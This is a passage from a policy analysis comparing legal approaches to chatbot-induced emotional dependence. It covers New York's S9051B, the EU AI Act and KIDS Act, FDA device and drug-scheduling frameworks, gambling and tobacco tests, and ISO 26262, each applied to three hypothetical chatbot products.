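New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bars features instead of requiring an assessment. It lists twelve categories of features that providers may not offer to minors or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. They include flattery, personal opinions, unsolicited questions about the user's feelings, and output that promotes self-harm, encourages secrecy or suggests that the chatbot has human emotions (Brinsa, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, 2026). The attorney general can add to the list.

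The law covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation. It exempts customer service bots only if they can't answer questions about anything else, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). This could be a problem for Product C because customers can sometimes talk a chatbot out of its instructions. If a 15-year-old got the shop's bot to discuss a breakup, the shop might lose the exemption.

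A provider could also be liable for a single reply. The law applies to features that produce the listed behaviour "at any point" in a conversation, and it does not expressly require a pattern. Suppose Product B sends ten million replies a day to New Yorkers who are under 18 or whose age it hasn't checked, and one in 100,000 breaks the rules. If a court treated each of those 100 replies as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. No provider can guarantee that its chatbot will never flatter a teenager, so much will depend on how the attorney general and the courts count violations.

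The line between encouragement and flattery is also unclear. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." A child who has just admitted to being bullied may need to hear something like that. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the law could restrict tutoring and homework tools, and that its vagueness raises free speech concerns.

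The rule on memory has a similar problem. A chatbot may not use what a minor told it about health, well-being or personal matters in a previous session, or more than twelve hours earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a child could mention a peanut allergy one day and ask about a peanut bar the next, and the chatbot might not be allowed to warn them.

S9051B could nevertheless protect some adults better than SB 1119 does. If Product A's maker hadn't checked a customer's age, the product's character could not talk about its own feelings or imply a relationship with that customer. The protection would end once the customer was shown to be an adult.

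### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

The EU has no law specifically on AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note in a briefing for the European Parliament's research service. Its general laws on AI, online platforms and personal data may still apply. The most relevant rule is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025.

The article bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the AI materially distorts a person's behaviour, by design or in effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

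A companion that role-plays grabbing a user's wrist at goodbye may well be manipulative, but the harm is hardly significant if the user stays for ten more minutes and then goes to bed. A regulator would have a better case if the same tactic had kept a 13-year-old up every night for months. An assistant that is just kind and always available would probably fall outside the ban even if some users became dependent on it, because it need not be manipulative or deceptive.

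The Commission's guidelines on the ban describe chatbots and other AI that mimics human interaction as particularly harmful to children because it can foster emotional dependence, according to 5Rights Foundation's *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*. But guidelines can't remove the need to show distorted behaviour and significant harm. The European consumer organisation BEUC refers to the Act's "feeble safeguards" in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026).

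### The KIDS Act proposal

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would set duties for providers of chatbots that minors can use. Article 14 would require them to avoid features and behaviour that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would cover both companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants, as Roeingh explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026).

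By default, a chatbot could not use a minor's past conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it. For example, it could still take into account that a child had mentioned suicide in an earlier conversation. Providers would have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. This exemption could matter for companion apps, because a small company can have many users.

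Galissaire explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026) that these duties would apply unless the provider had established that a user was over 18, and that the authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce them. Like SB 1119, the proposal relies on the provider's own assessment.

#### Why "likely" is hard to test

"Likely" could mean that a typical child would probably become dependent, or that some children probably would. Suppose Product B has ten million users who are minors in the EU, and 0.15% of them, or 15,000, show heightened attachment, the rate OpenAI estimated for all its users. A new personality that doubled the rate would affect another 15,000, but 99.7% of the children would still show no sign of heightened attachment. The new personality would clearly be lawful under the first reading and clearly unlawful under the second, but the second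 would also make the old personality and almost any popular chatbot unlawful.

Under a more workable reading, the question would be whether the design makes dependence more common than an alternative does. But this would still be difficult to test before release. A trial would need about 16,000 children in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.3%, even if it measured dependence perfectly. It would also have to last long enough for dependence to develop. A provider could instead measure a milder and more common outcome, such as separation distress, but would then have to argue that it predicts dependence.

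Roeingh describes a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. A test that checks each reply separately might pass all of these messages. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

It is equally unclear what counts as simulating a relationship. A chatbot can seem like a friend by being consistently kind and agreeable, without calling itself one. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Roeingh reads Article 14 more narrowly, as a limit on the designs that turn companionship into dependence. The Commission could settle this with guidance, preferably by specifying how to measure dependence, what to compare it with,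 and how large an increase would make a design unlawful.

#### Children under 13 and the next steps

The proposal would generally bar children under 13 from having social media accounts, but they could use chatbots under parental control. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questions this difference. In a YouGov survey that Galissaire describes, 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used AI, 14% confided in it. Parental controls are a weak safeguard if parents don't know their children use AI.

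The European Parliament may want to go further. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, it called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions as well as social media, with access from 13 if parents consent, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

The KIDS Act isn't binding yet either. The Commission calls it "adopted" because it has approved its own proposal. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, public feedback closed on 26 November 2026, and the Commission will pass a summary to the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Both must agree on a text before it can become law, and they may rewrite Article 14.

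### China's draft rules and bills in the US Congress

China's cyberspace regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The final wording and effective date are unconfirmed. The draft was unusually direct about dependence, and would bar providers from designing services with the goal of replacing human contact or inducing dependence. Providers would also have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and intervene in extreme cases. Users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a human would have to take over a conversation when someone explicitly raised suicide.

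The draft also required a security assessment when a provider launched such a service, and again when the service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The provider would file its report with the provincial regulator, so officials could object earlier than if the company kept the report in its own records. The drawback is that a provider would have to monitor the emotions of all its users, including adults who never agreed to this.

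In the United States, providers face a growing number of different state rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that differing state rules would complicate compliance without doing much for children. Ambrose favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over age verification and bans.

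A federal law could replace the patchwork of state rules if it overrode them. The best-known bill is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require providers to verify ages. Its current status is unconfirmed. A milder bill, which Senators Kim and Husted introduced in July 2026, would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes another bill, the CHATBOT Act, in Mullin's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026).

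### Enforcement under older laws

The best-known enforcement actions so far rely on laws that predate companion chatbots. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. In 2025, it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective way to check their ages. The fine shows that a regulator can act against a companion app without proving that anyone became dependent, but a company could correct both faults without changing how its chatbot behaves.

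In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The orders are part of a study and contain no allegations of lawbreaking. They could produce useful evidence because the Commission can compel companies to hand over information that outside researchers can't get.

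Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and attorneys general from eight more states followed in October. Those eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. This is mainly a deception claim, so the states don't need a chatbot law to bring it. They must show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, and its internal test results could become central evidence. A company that tests for dependence and releases a model despite bad results may therefore be in a worse position in court than one that never tested, unless the law also requires testing.

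## Risk classes from medical devices and medicines

The law already requires medical devices and medicines to be tested before sale, with more evidence required where the possible harm is greater. A regulator of chatbots could borrow a good deal from both systems. But they cover only products with a medical purpose, and the makers of most AI companions don't claim one.

### Device classes and routes to market

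The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Every maker must follow general rules, such as those on labelling and reporting injuries. For most Class I devices, such as ordinary bandages, those rules are enough, and the maker can start selling without a review.

Most Class II devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows, often without a clinical trial, that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A Class III device, such as a pacemaker, generally needs premarket approval, for which the maker must submit scientific evidence that it is safe and effective.

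The law puts a device with no equivalent on the market in Class III by default, even if it is fairly harmless. Its maker can use the De Novo route to ask for a lower class. reSET, an app for treating substance use disorder, took this route in 2017, and later therapy apps could claim equivalence to it. Even in Class II, the FDA's requirements for therapy apps without AI include hazard analysis and well-controlled clinical trials, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

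### The international matrix for medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a finer risk grid for software in 2014. The grid categorizes software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output influences the patient's care. Category IV is the highest risk.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step in care | Output only informs care |
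|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The forum also places software with several uses in the highest category that any of those uses would have. It treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without professional support. A chatbot that treated serious depression would therefore be in Category III if a therapist supervised its use and Category IV if the patient used it alone.

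The categories don't correspond exactly to the three US classes, and each country decides what evidence to require for them.

### Phases of medicine trials

Drug regulators let more people take a new medicine as more is learned about it. In Phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. In Phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug, which gives a first idea of whether it works and what its common side effects are. Phase 3 typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. If the regulator approves the drug, Phase 4 studies follow ordinary patients to detect harms that are rarer or take longer to appear. Separate rules, known as scheduling, restrict drugs that people may abuse or become dependent on.

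Even a large Phase 3 trial provides little evidence about rare harms. If none of 3,000 participants suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000.

A chatbot provider could widen access gradually, as drug trials do, starting with a few hundred closely watched users. The search for a safe dose is harder to copy. Phase 1 researchers usually start with a low dose and increase it until side effects appear, assuming that less is safer. The Kirk trials showed that this assumption can fail for a chatbot's warmth. Chatbot users also decide for themselves how much to use it.

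### How a "wellness" label keeps companions out

US law defines a medical device mainly by its intended use. The maker must intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. Since 2016, the definition has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

The FDA's *General Wellness*, a guidance document from January 2026, distinguishes wellness products from medical devices. A maker can claim that its wellness product helps people relax, manage stress or feel better about themselves, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder makes the product a medical device. Software that tracks sleep, work and exercise and "may help living well with anxiety" falls between the two. The FDA doesn't enforce its device rules against such software if it is low-risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's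 *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

Suppose two companies sell the same chatbot, but one advertises it as a way to unwind after work and the other as a treatment for anxiety disorder. Only the second company has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. The first company's product doesn't automatically become a medical device, even if most of its customers turn out to have anxiety disorders.

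The wellness policy covers only low-risk products. It excludes any product that pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. The FDA's examples of excluded products include sunlamps, lasers and brain stimulators. A lawyer could argue that the policy also excludes a manipulative companion chatbot that makes people dependent. Even if that argument succeeded, the FDA would still have to show that the chatbot met the definition of a device. If a product does qualify for the policy, that doesn't mean anyone has found it safe.

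US rules let the FDA infer a maker's intentions from a product's design and distribution as well as its label. A "companion" that took depressed users through a twelve-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy would be hard to present as a wellness product. A character that is merely affectionate gives the agency much less evidence of a medical purpose.

Most mental health software is unregulated. Tens of thousands of mental health apps were on the market in late 2025, but the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025). The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices of all kinds with an AI component, but none with generative AI.

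### The proposal to classify by actual use

*Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Singh, Vecchione and colleagues, 2025) criticises the reliance on intended use. Drawing on research at the institute Data & Society, it reports that language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them. It accuses many developers of choosing words like "wellness" and "companionship" to avoid the device rules.

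*AI Companions for Mental Health* (Gennari and Palmieri, 2026) argues that EU law has the same weakness. Classifying a product by its maker's stated purpose assumes that the maker knows the product's function before anyone uses it, but a chatbot's function can develop over months of conversation. When a friend who is also a therapist starts giving professional help, both people usually notice the change. There is no such signal with a chatbot, so a user can move from chatting to something like treatment without any of the usual protections. Gennari and Palmieri would therefore classify companions by their actual uses and effects.

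The usual objection is that such a rule would cover harmless products. In October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA not to treat tools outside the legal definition as devices (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The year before, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, had told an FDA committee that well-designed wellness chatbots could remain low-risk under the existing rules. Both represent businesses that would bear the cost of stricter rules, but the worry is reasonable, since people also use music, novels and diaries to cope with bad moods, and these shouldn't need clinical trials.

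General-purpose assistants make the problem much bigger. In a survey of 2,000 US adults, 24% had used language models for mental health, according to a comment to the FDA published by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025). If use alone determined whether a product was a medical device, every popular assistant would be one, and a company might need medical evidence to release an update that only improved how its assistant writes recipes.

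Classifying by effect would be more precise, since it would exclude diaries. But nobody knows a new chatbot's effects until people have used it, and a risk class is meant to decide which tests come before that. A regulator could instead classify a chatbot by its behavior, which can be checked before release. A chatbot that presents itself as a therapist, delivers a course of therapy or cultivates a romantic bond would need more evidence than one that answers a sad message kindly. This would cover many of the products that worry Singh and colleagues, but not everything that people find comforting.

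Stanford HAI's comment proposes requiring companies to designate a separate "therapy" version of their chatbots, with stricter safeguards. This would help people who seek support, but it would do less for someone like Daniel, who wasn't looking for support when he started.

### The FDA committee's meeting in November 2025

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. It considered only products that their makers intend for diagnosis or treatment, so companions and general-purpose assistants were formally out of scope. The main example was a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to an adult with major depression who had refused therapy.

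#### Control groups and blinding

FDA staff wanted advice on how to test such a product. According to *A New Mental Health Rx?* (McKay, 2025), the agency typically tests digital mental health treatments without AI in double-blind randomised trials, where neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting the treatment. Blinding patients is harder with a chatbot than with a pill, because a placebo pill can look exactly like the real one, but people can usually tell whether they are talking to a chatbot about their depression.

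Many studies compare people who get a treatment with people on a waiting list. If the treatment is a therapy chatbot, people who get it may report feeling better because they expected to, and people on the list may feel worse because they are still waiting. The committee thought waiting lists "may not be ideal", according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). John Torous, a psychiatrist on the panel, suggested comparing the chatbot with a mindfulness app or with a chatbot that talks about the weather. Both groups would then get something new to do on a screen, and researchers might be able to avoid telling participants which product they were testing.

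A weather chatbot is a good comparison for measuring the benefit of therapy, but not for measuring dependence, because people might grow attached to it too. If they did, a trial would show no difference even though both products caused harm. A trial of dependence therefore also needs a group with no chatbot.

#### Outcomes, over-the-counter sale and children

Committee members wanted measures of how well patients function in daily life and how often the chatbot misses someone in danger, as well as improvement on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. They listed overuse and dependence among the risks, and one member, Omer Liran, wanted the FDA to look for isolation and lost friendships after approval. A depression score could miss these problems, because a patient might feel less sad while seeing nobody.

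The committee considered a version sold without a prescription much riskier. For people already diagnosed, members would consider such a version only in mild cases and with evidence as strong as for supervised use. A version that diagnosed and treated people by itself would need far more evidence, including extensive randomised trials.

FDA staff then asked about prescribing the chatbot to depressed children, and the panel fell silent. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," said its chair, Ami Bhatt, according to McKay. Members called for large paediatric trials and continuous oversight by clinicians. These safeguards wouldn't apply to a depressed 15-year-old who confides in Product B, because its maker doesn't sell it as a treatment.

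### What the FDA has done since

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, published on 18 August 2026, contains another grid, which Lenz describes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). One axis ranks what the software does, from giving information without directing anyone to acting with full autonomy. The other ranks the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper does not settle how the grid relates to the three device classes or which generative AI products count as devices.

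The grid fits emotional dependence badly because dependence can develop without an incorrect output. A character that tells a lonely man every night that it enjoyed talking to him may never make a factual or clinical mistake. It also doesn't direct him to do anything, so it would rank low on both axes of the grid.

The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this for other devices but has been reluctant to do it. Its TEMPO pilot programme already does so partly, by exempting companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

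The discussion paper had received more than 500 comments by the autumn, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that drafting guidance on generative AI is now among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The priorities are goals, and the discussion paper is not binding.

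### AI Safety Levels for Mental Health

A scheme written specifically for mental health might avoid some of these problems. In *Making AI Safe for Mental Health Use*, the clinician Brenner proposes six levels, adapted from the safety levels that the AI company Anthropic uses for catastrophic risks. Brenner calls them preliminary.

| Level | Kind of system | Main risks listed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
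| 1 | General-purpose AI with no mental health function | None | Basic ethics guidelines |
| 2 | Educational content | Misinformation, dependency | Disclaimers, expert review, no personal advice |
| 3 | Conversational support and mood tracking | Mistaking AI for therapy, missed high-risk cases | Human oversight |
| 4 | Decision support for clinicians | Bias, over-reliance | Licensed professionals only, clinical validation |
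| 5 | Personalised therapeutic guidance by an autonomous AI | Psychological dependence, manipulation | Care shared with a human professional |
| 6 | Advanced systems with unknown capabilities | Unexpected behaviour, mass influence | Research settings only |

Product C is clearly at Level 1, but the other two products are hard to place. Product A provides conversational support, which suggests Level 3, but its maker markets it for romance and could claim Level 1. Product B's level can change within a single evening. It is at Level 1 when it plans a holiday, at Level 3 when it consoles someone after an argument, and arguably at Level 5 if it then writes that person a daily plan for controlling panic attacks.

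Product B would need human oversight at Level 3 but not at Level 1. If 1% of its 400 million users had one emotional conversation a week, and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, that oversight would require more than 8,000 full-time reviewers.

Two reviewers could easily disagree about such products, because each level combines what the system does, who may use it and how capable it is. A higher level isn't always more dangerous, since a Level 4 tool that only psychiatrists see may be safer than a Level 3 app with millions of users. The risks at Level 3 also omit dependence, even though people go to these products for emotional support. The scheme may work for products with a single function, but as it stands, regulators couldn't apply it consistently to general-purpose assistants.

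A romantic companion makes no clinical decisions, so a scale based on autonomy alone could rank it as low as a chatbot that tracks parcels. Such a scale would be simpler, though, and reviewers would probably agree more often about autonomy. Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan proposed levels of autonomy for mental health AI in *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (2024), and the FDA's committee also wanted a shared scale of autonomy and impact, like the one for self-driving cars.

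### Products A, B and C under the software matrix

None of the three example products belongs in the international matrix, because none of their makers intends a medical use. If a regulator dropped that condition and classified them by actual use, their risk classes would depend heavily on which users it considered.

Product A, the romantic companion, would be in Category II if loneliness counted as a non-serious condition and the character's company counted as a treatment for it. If a user with serious depression relied on the character as a therapist, the product would be in Category IV, because that user would have no professional support.

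Product B, the assistant, would be in Category I when it suggested ways to cope with mild low mood. Giving general information about serious depression would put it in Category II, and guiding a seriously depressed user through therapy exercises would put it in Category IV. Because a product takes the highest category of any of its uses, the whole assistant would then be in Category IV, including unrelated functions such as providing recipes.

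Product C, the shop's bot, would stay outside the matrix on any sensible reading.

The matrix therefore can't distinguish Product A from Product B, although Product A's design is more likely to make a given user dependent. The matrix's rows describe a condition the patient already has, and a healthy person who becomes dependent on Product A had none at the start.

### What transfers to chatbots

The most useful idea to borrow is requiring more evidence for riskier products. A regulator can require almost no evidence for a parcel-tracking bot and a controlled trial for a romantic companion, as long as it grades them by something relevant to dependence, such as how strongly they cultivate a bond with the user.

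The FDA's approach to change control would also suit conversational AI. The maker of an AI device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. Product B's maker could commit to repeating its long-conversation tests whenever it changed the assistant's memory or warmth, and to seeking a new review if the results fell outside an agreed range.

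Three assumptions behind medical testing don't hold for chatbots. The first is that the product is for a defined group of patients. A trial of an antidepressant enrols people with depression, but Product B's users include children, widowers and people who want help with a spreadsheet. Evidence that it is safe for one group may not apply to another.

Medical testing also assumes that the product stays the same, as a pill's formula does between the trial and the pharmacy. Stanford HAI's comment points out that companies frequently update the chatbots people use, and that users can customise them with memory and personas. Researchers usually test a different version, available through a programming interface for developers, and their results may have little bearing on the chatbot that users see. A change control plan covers the company's updates but not the personas that users write.

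Finally, a medical trial can often use one main clinical outcome. Researchers can test whether heart-monitoring software detects abnormal heartbeats, while mental health studies rely largely on self-reports. Dependence is even harder to assess because its possible outcomes can move in opposite directions. Loneliness and dependence moved in opposite directions in the MIT and OpenAI trial, so which trial condition looked safer would have depended on the main outcome a regulator chose.

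Even with a good measure of harm, a regulator would have to decide which benefits to weigh it against. Patients accept severe side effects from chemotherapy because cancer is worse. Many of Product A's customers have no illness, so the benefit might be an enjoyable evening or relief from loneliness. Medical regulators have little experience of deciding how much dependence such benefits justify.

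## Risk classes from addictive products, cars and toys

Regulators of addictive drugs, gambling and tobacco routinely make judgements of that kind. They grade a product by how readily people misuse it or lose control of their use, so a maker can't escape the rules by calling it a wellness aid. Car and toy safety rules show how to rate ordinary consumer products that aren't sold as treatments, though they have little to do with dependence.

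### Controlled drugs

US law sorts drugs that people may abuse into five schedules. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, Schedule I is for drugs, such as heroin, with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. Schedules II to V are for drugs with an accepted medical use, in descending order of their potential for abuse and the dependence that abuse may cause.

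The attorney general decides a drug's schedule but must first ask the health secretary for a scientific evaluation. The secretary's scientific findings are binding, and the attorney general can't control a drug if the secretary recommends against it. A chatbot regulator could divide the work the same way, so the officials who enforce the rules don't also decide whether a product causes dependence.

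Both officials work from eight factors in the U.S. Code. The table suggests how each might apply to a chatbot.

| Factor for a drug | Possible equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Actual or relative potential for abuse | How often users lose control of their use, compared with other chatbots |
| Evidence of its pharmacological effect | Trials of its manner, memory and voice |
| State of scientific knowledge | Number, length and quality of the studies |
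| History and current pattern of abuse | Records from earlier versions and similar products |
| Scope, duration and significance of abuse | How many users are dependent, for how long, and what they lose |
| Risk to public health | Effects on isolation and suicide across the population |
| Psychic or physiological dependence liability | Compulsive use and separation distress |
| Whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled substance | Whether users can easily turn it into a restricted companion |

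The factors apply to conversational AI better than the schedules do. Product A, the romantic companion, has no accepted medical use, which rules out Schedules II to V. Schedule I requires a high potential for abuse, so a companion with a moderate potential would not fit any schedule. The law avoids this problem for alcohol and tobacco by exempting them.

The usual definition of abuse is also too broad for chatbots. FDA's *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017) defines abuse as intentional, non-therapeutic use, even once, for a desired psychological effect. By that definition, anyone who opened Product A one evening to feel less lonely would be abusing it. The guidance's definition of psychological dependence is more useful because it is close to compulsive use of a chatbot. It defines dependence as impaired control over use, because of either the drug's rewards or the distress of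 being without it.

#### Laboratory tests of abuse potential

The FDA generally expects the maker of a new drug that acts on the brain to test its abuse potential before approval. Researchers usually begin with animals that have learned to press a lever for a known drug of abuse, and see whether they will also press it for the new drug. If the results are worrying, they then run a trial in people who use drugs recreationally but aren't dependent on them.

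Participants rate how much they like a drug from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. To qualify, they must rate a known drug of abuse at least 15 points differently from a placebo. Each participant then takes the placebo, the known drug and several doses of the new drug on separate occasions, without knowing which is which. In *The novel uncompetitive NMDA receptor antagonist esmethadone (REL-1017)*, the opioid oxycodone scored a median of 35 points above placebo. Esmethadone, the new drug, scored no higher than placebo at the two lower doses and 7 points higher at the highest. Recreational sedative users, however, liked the sleeping drug lemborexant about as much as two already controlled sleeping drugs, according to *The abuse potential of lemborexant, a dual orexin receptor antagonist*.

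The FDA presumes in its statistical tests that a new drug has abuse potential, and the maker must provide data that rule it out. Suppose a small trial of a companion chatbot estimates that it raises separation distress by 1 point, but the true increase could plausibly be as high as 6. The maker could truthfully report no significant effect. If the maker instead had to rule out an increase of more than 3 points, the same result would be a failure, and the maker would have to run a larger trial.

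The liking scale would be a poor measure of dependence on chatbots, because liking fell in the Kirk trials while separation distress rose. A better model is the FDA's test for physical dependence, in which researchers stop the drug abruptly at the end of a clinical trial and watch for withdrawal. A chatbot trial would also need a comparison chatbot known to cause dependence, much as drug trials use oxycodone, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

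### Gambling games

Gambling researchers have tried to grade games by their design, without running a trial of each one. Meyer, Häfeli and colleagues (2011) developed a scoring tool called ASTERIG from a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. ASTERIG distinguishes structural features of a game, such as how quickly one bet follows another, from situational ones, such as availability and advertising. Structural features encourage people to gamble regularly, while situational features mainly make gambling easier to reach. Operators can also use Gamgard, which displays a game's ratings on a "risk wheel". The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Gamgard evaluation final report* (2022) shows an example.

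Speed and continuity probably make gambling products riskier. *Challenges in the Measurement of Gambling Product Risk* (Delfabbro and Parke, 2022) cites surveys in which problem gambling was generally more common where people had ready access to continuous games with rapid, repeated bets.

It is less clear that a tool's total score predicts harm. Gambling machines score badly and are more closely linked to problem gambling than lotteries are, but the experts already knew of that link when they chose the features to score, so the match between score and harm is weak evidence. People with gambling problems often play several games, and those at most risk may seek out the fastest. A stronger test would be to score new games before launch and later check which ones had the most problem players. Even a valid score would describe only part of the risk. A Council of Europe report attributes online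 gambling problems to the combination of the activity, the person and the environment.

A chatbot would rate poorly on speed and continuity because it replies within seconds, the conversation has no natural end, and a new one is always available. But Product A and Product B share all these features, and Product C replies just as fast. Speed and continuity, which distinguish slot machines from lotteries, therefore hardly differ between these chatbots.

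Chatbots also reward people more predictably than slot machines do, because they usually give people what they ask for. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive use and traced users' dependence to getting exactly what they wanted with minimal effort. Some were hooked on escapist role-play, some on a companion, and some on "epistemic rabbit holes", in which they kept seeking more information. A tool that scored only how strongly users bond with a chatbot could therefore miss people who stay up all night writing stories with it or asking it questions.

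A chatbot version of ASTERIG would need its own list of features, such as claims to have feelings, appeals when the user says goodbye, and unprompted messages. *Pictograms to aid laypeople in identifying the addictiveness of gambling products* offers a criterion for choosing them, counting a component as addictive if it could contribute to impaired control, to gambling taking priority over other things, or to continuing despite harm. A regulator could check such a list in a day, much faster than a trial could be completed. But until somebody tests whether the scores predict dependence, a low score should not excuse a provider from running the trial.

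### Tobacco's test of the whole population

Under a 2009 US law, the FDA may authorise a new tobacco product only if selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency must consider the population as a whole, including whether current users would become more or less likely to quit and non-users more or less likely to start. It has rejected many flavoured e-cigarettes because their makers hadn't shown that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the risk of attracting young people.

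A milder companion app could pass or fail the same test. Suppose 5% of Product A's users are dependent, and a rival app would reduce the rate to 2%. If 100,000 people switched to the rival, there would be 3,000 fewer dependent users. But if the rival also attracted 400,000 people who had never used a companion app, and 2% of them became dependent, that would add 8,000 cases, for a net increase of 5,000. The rival would reduce the total number of dependent users only if it attracted fewer than 150,000 newcomers. That number depends on marketing, price and the alternatives, so no laboratory test of the app could determine it.

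Non-users can also lose something. Daniel's sister no longer gets his Sunday phone calls, and his football team has lost a player. Most chatbot studies measure only effects on the user, so a regulator applying the tobacco test would also have to ask for evidence about families and friends.

### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

Carmakers and their suppliers use the international standard ISO 26262 to decide how much care each electronic system needs. Engineers give three scores to a particular fault in a particular situation, such as a loss of braking on a motorway.

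Severity runs from 1, for light or moderate injuries, to 3, for injuries that are likely to kill. Exposure is 4 if the situation takes up more than 10% of driving time, 3 for 1% to 10%, 2 for less than 1%, and 1 if it is very rare. Controllability depends on whether the people involved could avoid the harm. It is 1 if at least 99% of drivers could, 2 if at least 90% could, and 3 if fewer could, so a higher score means less control.

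The standard gives the result in a table, but adding the scores produces the same answer. A total of 10 means automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest level. A total of 9 means ASIL C, 8 means ASIL B and 7 means ASIL A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. These letters are unrelated to the three example products. Addition works because each step in exposure or controllability changes the probability roughly tenfold, so adding steps is like multiplying probabilities.

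The same method could be applied to the hazard that a chatbot draws a user away from friends and family. Severity could be 1 for passing upset, 2 for lasting damage to relationships, work or health, and 3 for death. Exposure could be the share of use in which people seek comfort or company, and controllability could be the share of affected users who would cut back in time to avoid harm.

| Product | Severity + exposure + controllability | Level |
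|---|---|---|
| A, the romantic companion | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | ASIL C |
| B, the assistant, with a typical user | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 | ASIL A |
| B, with a user who is already dependent | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | ASIL C |
| C, the shop's bot | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Ordinary quality management |

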